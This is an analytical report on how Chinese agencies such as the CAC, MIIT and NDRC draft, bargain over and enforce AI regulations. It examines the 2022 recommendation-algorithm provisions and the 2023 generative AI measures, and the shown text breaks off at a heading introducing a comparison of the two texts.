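# How China's AI Rules Are Drafted, Bargained Over and Enforced, and What This Means for Its International Promises

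## Who writes AI rules in China, and three explanations of how they do it

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules, each aimed at one kind of product or harm. The national legislature has not passed a general AI law. Since 2021, central agencies have issued binding rules on the algorithms that choose what people see online, synthetic images and voices, generative AI services such as chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, and chatbots that imitate human company. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has led the drafting of most of these rules, and other agencies have co-signed them.

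Sheehan (2023) argues in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the rules matter because their specific requirements shape how Chinese companies build and release their products. He sees a blind spot in the common view abroad that the rules matter little because Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party can disregard them.

Since the 1980s, political scientists have asked who decides what a Chinese rule will contain and who decides whether anyone applies it. One explanation is that agencies bargain over the text. Another is that the text matters less than what provincial officials and companies later do with it. A third, newer and less developed, focuses on the committees that write technical standards. A rival to all three is the claim that under Xi the Party centre now overrides everyone below it. The question matters to foreign governments because the value of a promise from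 Beijing depends on Beijing's ability to make its own ministries and provinces keep it.

### The bodies and what they want

The Party and the state have parallel hierarchies, and the Party's is senior. Xi leads the Politburo Standing Committee, which is at the top of the Party hierarchy. Below it, Party commissions each bring ministers together around one subject. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi also chairs, covers the internet. In March 2023 the leadership announced a Central Science and Technology Commission, though Sheehan expected it to work mostly on developing technology and little on regulating it.

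Sheehan ranks the leadership's goals for AI policy. Control over information and political stability come first, followed by addressing AI's social and economic harms and creating a business climate in which China can lead the world in the technology. Being admired abroad as a regulator is a "nice-to-have". Xi told the Politburo in a 2018 speech that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) point out in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that the Chinese word he used for "safe", *anquan*, covers both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who talks about AI *anquan* may be referring to a faulty model, a leaked state secret or a forbidden political opinion.

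On the state side, the National People's Congress is the legislature. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, is its executive body under the Congress's *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (2024). The State Council's best-known contribution to AI policy is the 2017 plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Qiao-Franco and van Beek class this plan with the "wish lists", documents that announce goals and leave the means to the ministries. Neither the State Council nor the legislature helped write the early AI rules.

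That work fell to the CAC, which is both a state agency and an organ of the Party's Central Committee. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) gives the Chinese phrase for this arrangement, "one body with two nameplates". Lingua Sinica's profile *Cyberspace Administration of China* describes the CAC as the executive arm of Xi's cyberspace commission and names its director as Zhuang Rongwen, who is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Party status gives the CAC more influence than an ordinary ministry, but that influence took time to build. The CAC took charge of all online content in August 2014, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes it as struggling at first to rein in the propaganda department, the police ministry and other agencies with more resources. By 2021 it was powerful enough to act against a major company. DigiChina's *Behind the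 Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts how the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review that July against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion in New York, and barred it from registering new users. In AI policy the CAC cares most about what the public sees in feeds and chatbots, and it usually favours the stricter option.

Two ministries usually favour looser rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates industry and telecoms, and wants Chinese firms to build and sell AI. It also supervises a think tank, the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, whose specialists have worked closely with the CAC. This gives the MIIT a way to influence drafts it does not write. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) gives priority to research. It led AI policy in the years after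 the 2017 plan and set up an expert committee on AI ethics in 2019, but it did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or synthetic content.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, came to AI regulation late. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace its rise to the period after November 2022, when the economy was weak and ChatGPT had shown Chinese leaders that their companies were behind. The NDRC signed the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) directly after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. It also pushed to require officials to assess how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. Qiao-Franco and van Beek, writing a few months earlier, had expected the same turn towards growth to strengthen MOST and the MIIT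 instead. In both accounts, an agency's influence depends on what the leadership is worried about.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and treats AI as a matter of fraud, other crime and public order. The State Administration for Market Regulation oversees competition and consumer protection. Both signed the rule on recommendation algorithms, but only the Ministry of Public Security signed the later rule on synthetic content.

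Provincial governments have reasons both to control AI companies and to promote them. The CAC has the same dual Party and state structure at the local level, so each province has an office responsible for online content. But provincial governments also want investment, tax revenue and Beijing's approval. Liaoning, in the north-east, has announced plans for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe high-tech zones, including 17 national AI pilot zones, where companies may bypass certain regulations. Provincial officials can also impose tighter controls. Authorities in Zhejiang reportedly screen investors before they may meet the managers of DeepSeek, the start-up whose model put China at the AI frontier in early 2025.

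The last of these bodies is TC260, the national technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI. Singer and Sheehan describe it as associated with the CAC. It turns the CAC's demands into tests that a company can pass or fail, rather than setting its own policy as a ministry does. Both the CAC and the companies have reasons to want such tests.

### Laws, rules, standards and guidance

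The constitution ranks highest among Chinese legal instruments, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues on its own authority, rank below laws. Department rules, which one or more central agencies issue, rank below administrative regulations. Provinces and larger cities make local regulations and rules within these limits. The Legislation Law governs this system, and its latest amendment dates to March 2023, according to the China Justice Observer's *Legislation Law of China (2023)* (2023).

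The amendment has some bearing on a hybrid like the CAC. On its face, the law used to give the power to issue department rules to ministries, commissions and agencies directly under the State Council. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that the new text adds other bodies designated by national laws, such as the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. In NPC Observer's reading, the change lets the legislature give more bodies of this type the power to make rules, and subjects them to the Legislation Law's procedures.

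Almost all the binding AI rules are department rules. Under Chinese penalty law, the only penalties such rules can create by themselves are warnings, public criticism and capped fines. Heavier penalties must be based on a higher-ranking law. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that the AI rules often take their legal basis from the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and from the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021. A regulator that punishes an AI company severely will probably cite one of these laws in its notice.

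Many guidance documents, such as opinions, notices and action plans, rank below the department rules. For example, nine Party and state bodies issued the 2021 Guiding Opinions on algorithms, which set the direction of regulation for the next three years. There are also standards. National standards with the prefix GB bind everyone they cover, while those marked GB/T are formally voluntary. TC260 also issues technical documents with less formal standing than either.

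Party documents have no formal place in the hierarchy of Chinese law, but they often start the rule-making process. In December 2020 the Central Committee published an outline for building a "rule-of-law-based society", the first Party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Eight months later the CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms.

### From idea to final text

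Sheehan gives the most detailed account in English of how an AI rule comes about, describing a "policy funnel" with four layers. The process starts with a real-world event, such as the release of ChatGPT. Xi's stated priorities and Party ideology then define what kind of problem it is. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions, within limits that depend on how sensitive the subject is. Finally, the Party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into a legal text.

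In the last layer, the CAC has followed a fairly regular process. It first gets approval to regulate an issue from the Central Committee or another high body. It then writes a draft, often with experts from think tanks that belong to the MIIT or MOST, and publishes it for public comment, normally for at least thirty days. After revisions, other agencies sign the rule, and the final text appears with an effective date. Sheehan thinks the signatures commit the other agencies to the rule and bring in their enforcement powers. The rule on recommendation algorithms took four months from public draft to final text, the one on synthetic content took ten, and the Interim Measures took three.

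The funnel is a useful map but a looser explanation, because Sheehan allows ideas to "pinball" back and forth between the layers, and allows the order and weight of the layers to change with the subject. Almost any history of a rule would fit that. A reader can test the narrower claim that most of the action so far has taken place in the last two layers, among experts and agencies, with the top leaders setting only the direction. If that is right, earlier versions of a rule's provisions should appear in academic articles, press investigations and company reports published before the draft. Provisions that first appear in the draft, or that come directly from a leader's speech, would weaken the claim.

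### Bargaining among agencies

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the theory of fragmented authoritarianism in their 1988 book *Policy Making in China*. China divides authority by function among ministries and by territory among provinces, and many of these bodies cannot give one another orders because they have the same rank. In their account, a leader who wants a new policy therefore needs the agreement of several organisations that control the money, staff, information or legal powers it requires. Each uses that control to shift the policy towards its own interests. As a result, policy changes slowly and incrementally, and the final text already includes the wishes of the people who will have to carry it out.

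In *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, Lieberthal and Lampton (1992) define bargaining strictly, as negotiation over resources among units that can in effect veto each other. They trace its growth to the reforms of the 1980s, when local governments acquired money outside the central budget and officials no longer risked a purge for backing a proposal that lost. Lieberthal also insists that the theory never portrayed the leaders as helpless. They could still change the rules of the system, and nobody below them seriously questioned their right to do so.

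The theory's evidence came from the economic ministries, which had let in foreign researchers. For the 1992 volume, the editors invited specialists on other parts of the state to test the theory, and bargaining proved much rarer there. In education, Lynn Paine found what she called "groping", in which Beijing set vague standards, localities applied them flexibly, and both sides adjusted as they went. Melanie Manion, who studied officials' retirement, found that middle-ranking officials treated an ambiguous policy as no policy at all. Nina Halpern studied the research institutes that advised the premier and found "competitive persuasion", in which advisers tried to win over leaders but had little to trade. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining needs at least two conditions, tangible resources at stake and some leeway in how officials carry out a policy.

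These limits matter for AI because the CAC grew out of the propaganda bureaucracy, where the theory has always applied less well. Ministries probably do not bargain over which political statements a chatbot must avoid, since there is no budget to divide and little leeway. They are more likely to bargain over what compliance will cost companies, which agency gets to approve a product, and who controls data. The scholars who comment on CAC drafts look more like Halpern's advisers than like ministries with a veto.

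Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, kept the theory's account of the rules of policymaking but argued that the barriers to entry had fallen for "policy entrepreneurs": journalists, non-governmental organisations, and officials with only a marginal connection to a policy. Their main tool was framing. In a dispute over a dam near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan, opponents replaced the official theme of developing the west with one of protecting China's cultural heritage. That gave the Cultural Relics Bureau, and through it the Ministry of Culture, a legitimate reason to intervene. Similarly, in AI policy, the technology company Tencent popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it in the title of a rule. But Mertha wrote before Xi took power, and Sheehan observes that the range of politically sensitive subjects has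 kept growing since. In the AI cases, the newcomers are mostly professors and companies, and campaigning organisations are far less visible.

### The gap between rule and practice

A rule agreed in Beijing can still change very little in practice. *Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) argues that local officials carried out some policies and ignored others because of how the Party managed them. Superiors one level up controlled their careers and judged them by targets, and some duties were easier to count than others. So local officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, cremate their dead and limit births. The policies they neglected were mainly those that protected ordinary people, such as the bans on excessive levies and the use of force.

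Applied to AI, this suggests that regulators will enforce what they can count, such as filings, labels and deleted accounts, and neglect duties like fairness or the prevention of addiction. Singer and Sheehan report a similar pattern in the early rules. Platforms added a switch to turn off personalised recommendations, but the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce. The analogy is limited because O'Brien and Li studied villages, which are numerous, remote and hard for higher officials to monitor. There are few large AI developers, and an official in Beijing can test a chatbot by typing a question into it. The enforcement gap should therefore be small for anything visible in a public product and larger for what happens inside a company, such as how it chooses training data or tests a model before release.

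Scholars also disagree about what the gap means. Zhou (2010), in *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China*, describes local governments forming alliances to weaken directives from above. He finds the practice so persistent that he treats it as part of how the system works. Commenting on Zhou's article, O'Brien concludes that if the system depends on officials ignoring many instructions, scholars of weak implementation have taken the centre's announcements too seriously. Vivian Zhan goes further in an interview with the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026). She sees selective enforcement as statecraft, in which leaders use policies as flexible tools, applying them where it suits a political purpose. The difference matters to anyone relying on a Chinese promise, because a government that cannot close the gap is an unreliable partner even when it means well,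 while one that keeps the gap open on purpose could close it if it wanted to.

The central government usually closes this gap with campaigns. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes a pattern that has developed in China over three decades, in which long periods of lax enforcement with few inspections alternate with short periods of strong, coercive enforcement. Campaigns get quick results against the violations they target, but companies learn to wait them out. *Regularized campaigns as a new institution for effective governance* examines a later variant meant to fix that weakness, the central government's recurring waves of environmental inspections. It argues that repetition persuades local officials that the priority will last. It also finds that when enforcement is left to local officials, firms that matter to the local economy escape it. Whether AI enforcement follows either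 pattern can be checked by looking at whether penalties cluster around announced campaigns and whether those campaigns recur.

### Standards committees as makers of working rules

Department rules on AI tend to state duties in a sentence, such as that a provider must take "effective measures" or keep its training data lawful and accurate. Engineers and provincial officials need a more exact test to build to these duties or check compliance with them, so whoever writes the test decides much of what the rule means. Singer and Sheehan say TC260 played this role for the Interim Measures. In their account, its technical documents were still burdensome but gave developers clearer paths to compliance than the rule had.

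Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the same standards as non-binding guidelines. Both descriptions can be right, because a formally voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice once an official uses it to decide whether a product may launch. They add that regulators also like standards because a technical document is an easy way to experiment. An agency can revise it without reopening a rule that seven agencies signed.

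Standards also give companies a way to take part in rule-making. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, argue from case studies of child protection and content regulation that the Chinese state, companies and society produce the norms of AI governance together. Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, calls the technology industry a co-regulator that uses differences between localities to advance its interests. If they are right, standards committees that include company engineers should be one place to see this influence. However, neither work is mainly about standards. The view that standards bodies are the real rule-makers is inferred from a few cases, while fragmented authoritarianism is supported by decades of fieldwork.

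### The claim that the centre now decides

Each of these explanations assumes that the leadership loses some of its power to bodies below or beside it. Xi has tried to prevent this throughout his time in office, using Party commissions, anti-corruption drives and what officials call "top-level design". The centralisation thesis holds that he has largely succeeded, at least where national security is involved.

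Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that decentralised AI development worked as long as Chinese firms could buy what they needed abroad. Local governments pursued growth, often at the expense of Beijing's strategic aims. For example, China aimed to supply 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but supplied an estimated 30% in 2024. Once American export controls cut off foreign chips, local government subsidies could not make up for the loss, and the central government took over coordination from 2022. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries.

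The evidence only partly supports this argument. One of the two policy documents Bartley cites for the post-2022 shift dates from 2021. Xi's complaint is also partly evidence against the shift, since it shows that localities were still going their own way three years after the centre had supposedly taken charge. Bartley settles on a hybrid, in which the Party asserts vertical control over technologies it considers strategic and leaves the rest to older practices. All of his material concerns AI development (chips, data centres and industrial subsidies), and it is unclear whether it applies to rules on chatbots and content labels.

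Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, ran a similar test on military-civil fusion, the programme to integrate civilian and defence industries. Xi set up a commission for the programme in 2017 and chaired it himself, so it should have been an easy case for centralisation. Lim still found that the NDRC, the military and the agency that oversees state-owned companies seemed to have different goals, and that about a dozen defence conglomerates had reason to resist. Lim reached no firm conclusion, but suggested adding hierarchy to the bargaining theory before discarding it.

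Specialists see little sign that Xi directs AI rules personally. Sheehan found no evidence by 2023 that he was managing the details. State media had not credited him with directing the rules, as they often do in other fields, and the texts lacked the uncompromising approach to trade-offs that marked his interventions on private tutoring and Covid-19. This conclusion rests partly on what state media did not report. Qiao-Franco and van Beek reached the same conclusion two years later, but they draw on Sheehan's work, so their finding is not fully independent. This may also have changed since DeepSeek's success. Singer and Sheehan report that some of the company's employees have had to surrender their passports, and that China has told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. These security controls on people were imposed without any published AI rule.

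### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap and are rarely stated as predictions. The table lists what an outsider could expect to observe if each were true. Most of these expectations are inferences from the theories and do not appear in this form in the original works.

| Explanation | Drafts | Co-signing agencies | Local variation | Penalties | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
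| Bargaining among agencies | Final text moves towards the interests of the agencies that join | Signers multiply when a rule touches more agencies' territory | Moderate; provinces use the leeway that compromise wording leaves | Each agency enforces its own part under its own law | Agencies with opposed interests sign the CAC's draft unchanged |
| Implementation gap | Ambitious, vague duties survive into the final text | Little effect on outcomes | Wide; provinces go easy on firms they need | Few in normal times, many during campaigns, mostly for things officials can count | Steady, uniform penalties, including for hard-to-measure duties and against locally important firms |
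| Standards bodies | Rule leaves key terms open; a technical document soon fills them in | Matter less than who sits on the committee | Shrinks once a standard appears | Mostly refusals and delays at the approval stage | Officials and companies disregard the standard, or practice differs as much after it as before |
| Centralisation | Drafts follow Party documents; revisions follow shifts in leaders' priorities | Agencies sign what the centre has settled | Small wherever leaders invoke national security | Fast and severe, even against national champions | A rule the leaders asked for stalls for years, or provinces shield firms from it |
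| Policy funnel | Provisions have ancestors in earlier expert, press or company writing | The CAC drafts; others join at the end | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Provisions appear with no earlier public trace |

Some observations will fit more than one row. The best example is a draft that gets milder before it becomes final. The economic agencies may have pushed back (bargaining), the top leadership may have decided that growth now mattered more than control, or scholars and companies may have made a persuasive case (the funnel). To tell these explanations apart, one has to look at which provisions changed, whose published objections the changes match, and whether the leadership changed its tone before or after the revision.

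Signatures are just as ambiguous. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence that affects budgets and careers. Four agencies signed the rule on recommendation algorithms, three signed the rule on synthetic content, and seven signed the Interim Measures. The increase to seven may reflect hard negotiation, or only that generative AI affects more ministries' work than a news feed does.

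### What outsiders can see

The public record is better than China's reputation for secrecy suggests. The CAC publishes most drafts as well as final texts, so anyone can compare them line by line. Its online registry shows a shortened version of each algorithm filing. Regulators publicise some penalties and announce campaign results. In 2025 the CAC issued its first annual report on internet law, a 278-page document according to Lingua Sinica's *Laying Down the Law* (2025). Chinese legal scholars who advise on drafts also write articles about them, and some of these scholars talk to foreign researchers, as do company staff.

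Most of the steps that would show which explanation is right are not public. Ministries do not publish the comments they send one another on a draft, and the Party's commissions do not release minutes. Provincial offices receive internal instructions on how strictly to review a product, and companies learn of them by word of mouth. Officials can also summon a company for a private talk and get it to change its product without issuing a penalty notice, so a low number of published penalties is weak evidence of lax enforcement.

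Whom researchers can interview affects their theories, as it did in the 1980s. Lieberthal admitted that fragmented authoritarianism rested on interviews with the one part of the bureaucracy that would talk, and that no foreign scholar had regular access to anyone of ministerial rank. Today's researchers on AI policy can reach professors, think-tank staff and company lawyers much more easily than the leadership of the CAC or the police ministry. Accounts based on such interviews will tend to give professors, think tanks and companies a large role, which may partly reflect who was available to interview.

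## The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

China's first binding rule on algorithms, the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (the Provisions), took effect on 1 March 2022. The Provisions cover software that picks items for a news feed, ranks search results, compiles a list of trending topics or assigns orders to delivery riders. They do not use the term "artificial intelligence". In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) looks for the origin of each group of clauses. He concludes that official worry about online news came first, and that concerns about workers, prices and competition came later.

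### News feeds, delivery riders and the crackdown on platforms

The dispute over recommendation algorithms began with Jinri Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not try to teach its users any values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that editors-in-chief mattered even more in an age of algorithms. In September 2017 its website published articles on three consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms, citing vulgar content, copyright violations, and readers trapped in an "information cocoon" where they never met other viewpoints.

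Regulators punished ByteDance before they had a rule on algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang apologised. Sheehan thinks the Party's deepest objection was that an algorithm now determined which stories were prominent, whereas the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that.

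The CAC spent the next two years learning the subject. In 2019, at its request, an industry alliance set up a committee under the MIIT's think tank. The committee drafted a pledge for companies and technical requirements for news recommendation. That December the CAC issued a broad rule on online content that required platforms to adjust their trending lists by hand so that approved material appeared there. Platforms also had to respect users' "right to make selections", which the rule did not explain. When the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms a year later, the CAC was the obvious agency to write them. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting the subject onto the Party's list.

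Advisers who worked on the Provisions told Sheehan that a magazine article was the reason for the clause on workers. In September 2020 *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation that drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists such as Sun Ping. Meituan and Ele.me together had 98% of the food-delivery market. Their algorithms had cut delivery times so far that riders ran red lights to keep up, and some died. The article caused a public outcry, and state media joined in. In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. Riders had also been going on strike for years, but the police often detained the leaders.

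Sheehan links the bans on anti-competitive algorithms and excessive price discrimination to the wider crackdown on technology firms. In late 2020 the authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, after its founder, Jack Ma, gave a defiant speech. The State Administration for Market Regulation then brought a series of cases against large platforms, while Xi promoted "common prosperity", a drive to narrow the wealth gap.

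### The main duties

Under Article 17, a platform must offer users either a version of its service that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users can also delete the tags a platform uses to describe their interests. If an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights, the platform must explain it. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar right to refuse personalised marketing.

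Article 21 prohibits "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms based on a customer's habits, such as charging loyal customers more because they are unlikely to leave. Article 20 requires companies that use algorithms to dispatch workers to protect those workers' lawful pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and rewards. The article sets no minimum delivery time or maximum working day.

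The duties on public opinion are the most extensive. Platforms must spread "positive energy" and put content with "mainstream" values on front pages and trending lists. They may not generate fake news or carry news from outlets the state has not approved. Article 14 bars them from manipulating trending lists to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires them to intervene in the same lists by hand, so in practice they may shape opinion only in the direction the authorities want. Companies whose algorithms could sway the public must register them with the CAC.

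### What changed between draft and final text

The CAC published the draft on its own on 27 August 2021. It adopted the final text at a meeting on 16 November, and the MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator agreed to it. All four agencies issued it on 31 December. The table compares *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) with *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), both translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

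| Duty | August 2021 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Switch for personalisation | Included; penalties left to other laws | Included; the Provisions set their own penalties |
| Price discrimination | Included; penalties left to other laws | Nearly unchanged |
| Workers | General duty to protect their rights | Names pay, rest and vacation; penalties left to other laws |
| Competition | Bans "improper competition" and favouring a platform's own products | Separate article adds monopoly and obstruction of rivals; "self-preferencing" disappears |
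| Approved content on trending lists | The rule sets its own penalties | Penalties left to other laws and rules |
| Breaking up repetitive feeds | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Discriminatory user tags | Banned | Ban removed |
| Maximum fine | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

Sheehan and DigiChina both attribute the competition article to the market regulator joining as a co-signatory, and Sheehan presents it as an example of bargaining for a co-signature. This is plausible but explains only part of the text. The CAC's draft already mentioned improper competition, and the final version dropped the draft's fairly specific ban on self-preferencing. The clauses on workers and prices were also in the draft, before any other agency had signed.

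So the CAC seems to have taken up other agencies' causes more than it traded clauses for their signatures. If it had been trading, the labour ministry should have signed, since the rules cover pay and rest, but it did not. The broadcasting regulator did not sign either, although it had banned one of ByteDance's apps and had co-signed the general guidance on algorithms in September 2021. The agencies that did sign gave up little, because Article 32 sends violations of the price, labour and competition clauses to whichever authority already has powers under other laws. Market regulators could also act without the CAC. In November 2021 the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *上海市网络交易平台网络营销活动算法应用指引（试行）* (2021) set out guidelines for algorithms in online marketing, based on consumer, price and competition law.

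A serious weakness in this argument is that a comparison of published texts could miss the bargaining altogether. A CAC draft goes to other ministries before the public sees it, and the CAC and the market regulator may have settled their differences by August, since they had worked together on the riders' document only a month earlier. The comparison also cannot show who wanted the weaker wording on repetitive feeds or discriminatory tags. Companies had an interest in both changes, and so did the MIIT as the industry's promoter, but that is a guess.

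Political pressure from above influenced which subjects the rules covered more than their wording. The Party's 2020 outline named recommendation algorithms after the CAC had pushed for their inclusion, and the State Council took up the riders' cause after the public had. Earlier versions of most of the main clauses appear in newspaper articles, committee papers or the CAC's own 2019 rule, as Sheehan's policy funnel predicts.

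### Do the switches work?

Companies quickly added switches for turning off recommendation algorithms. TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022) lists the short-video app Douyin, the search engine Baidu, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app WeChat among those that had one by mid-March 2022. But *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, in the state newspaper China Daily, complained that most apps hid the switch deep in their privacy and advertising settings.

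Xiong Jie, an IT professional, had already tried the switches on two apps when he wrote about them on 2 March, in an article translated by CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. After he opted out on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, the main page showed at most three new items a day, kept repeating old answers and never included anything from the site's own list of popular topics. He suspected that Zhihu was making the alternative dull on purpose. This was one user's rough count on one app, but it points to a weakness in Article 17, which sets no standard for the service users get after opting out. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) also points out that a general recommendation algorithm still applies to users who opt out.

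Some platforms also switched personalisation back on after users had opted out. A law student sued a social media platform in Shanghai because its opt-out from personalised advertising expired after six months. Ji (2022), in the newspaper column *早该如此*, reports that the court rejected the idea that silence could count as consent. After mediation, the platform ended the automatic reset and paid compensation. Ji adds that the practice was probably not limited to one company.

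Companies have a commercial reason to discourage opting out. In the field experiment described in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some Douyin users to turn off personalisation for four weeks. Compared with a control group, they used Douyin significantly less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Their opinions did not become more or less polarised, which fits poorly with the theory of information cocoons, though four weeks may be too short to tell.

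Because the researchers paid people to opt out, the experiment cannot show how many would do so unprompted. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) registered a trial closer to that question, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*. They planned to tell Douyin users about the benefits of opting out, then check screenshots of 1,200 people's settings. They have not posted results in the trial registry.

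### Inspections and campaigns

The CAC began its first enforcement drive five weeks after the Provisions took effect. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022) describes a plan in which companies would first inspect themselves, and joint teams led by the CAC would then visit some of them, especially large platforms that could influence opinion. Provincial offices could inspect others. The drive would run until early December, and the notice did not require inspectors to publish their findings.

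The CAC's figures for that year are of limited help because they cover every kind of online violation. According to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023), the authorities investigated 8,608 websites and platforms, warned 6,767 and fined 512. Inspectors may also have lacked the skills to judge what they saw. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of a meeting where ByteDance staff had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

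In November 2024 the same four agencies announced another campaign. Its targets included information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, harm to delivery workers and higher prices for loyal customers, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). The Provisions had covered most of these problems nearly three years earlier, but the agencies evidently did not consider them solved. Companies had until the end of December to examine themselves, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*. Officials would verify the results in January and complete a deeper assessment by 14 February 2025.

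The campaign went further on information cocoons than the Provisions, which only encouraged platforms to break up repetitive feeds. The notice came with a checklist that gave companies a more detailed test for the few months of the campaign. According to Cai's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a law firm's guide for companies, the checklist covered how users choose their interests, how platforms manage tags and whether measures against addiction have any effect.

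In response, Douyin let users review and adjust their preferences, and Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, added an "Explore More" button. Douyin also opened a website on how its algorithm predicts behaviour (TechNode, *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues*, 2025), three years after Article 16 began requiring platforms to publicise how their algorithms work. A CAC official quoted in Dou's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (2025) admitted that some features were ineffective and that feeds still fell short of what the public expected, and promised regular inspections.

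Trending lists are controlled much more closely. At a forum in March 2025, the head of Weibo, a microblogging site, said that media outlets had supplied 96% of the social and current-affairs topics on its trending list in 2024. He also said that Weibo gives extra weight to content that outlets label as original (Li, Lei and Zhou, *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*). A CAC bureau organised the forum, so he had good reason to present Weibo as obedient. Six months later, Beijing's cyberspace office disciplined Weibo and the video app Kuaishou for filling their lists with celebrity gossip. The measures included warnings and orders to correct the problem (Luo and Li, *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*, 2025). The legal basis named in the Kuaishou case was the CAC's 2019 content rule (GMT8 Press, *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case*, 2025), so the CAC could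 have punished this kind of failure without the Provisions.

### Did riders' conditions improve?

The delivery companies changed their software. An engineering manager told Sheehan in July 2022 that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its registry filing that it calculates four estimates of the delivery time and gives riders the longest. But in late 2024 regulators were again telling platforms to correct algorithms that exploit riders, as Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024) reported.

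Meituan then announced eight changes, including measures against fatigue and more openness about how it assigns orders. It also told Wang that it would gradually end deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025 and rely more on rewards (*平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*). These statements describe the company's own plans and do not measure riders' pay, hours or injuries. A longer delivery-time estimate helps a rider little if the platform also assigns more orders or pays less for each. Sheehan did not try to measure the effect on riders either, but the anecdotal evidence he had by early 2024 suggested that their work was still exhausting and insecure.

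## The generative AI measures of 2023: what changed between draft and final text

The CAC took years to prepare its rules on recommendation algorithms, but it drafted rules on generative AI within five months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. In March the search company Baidu opened an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot. The CAC published its draft on 11 April and took comments until 10 May.

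The provisions on synthetic content, in force since January, already covered AI-generated text as well as images, audio and video. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a set of expert reactions from that April, Sheehan explained that the CAC had written those provisions with deepfakes in mind, before tens of millions of people were using chatbots, and was now rushing out a rule better suited to text.

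The CAC approved a revised version on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed, according to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. It issued the rule on 10 July jointly with the NDRC, MOST, the MIIT, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The final title added the word "Interim", and the rule took effect on 15 August. MERICS, a German research institute on China, counts it among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history.

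### The two texts side by side

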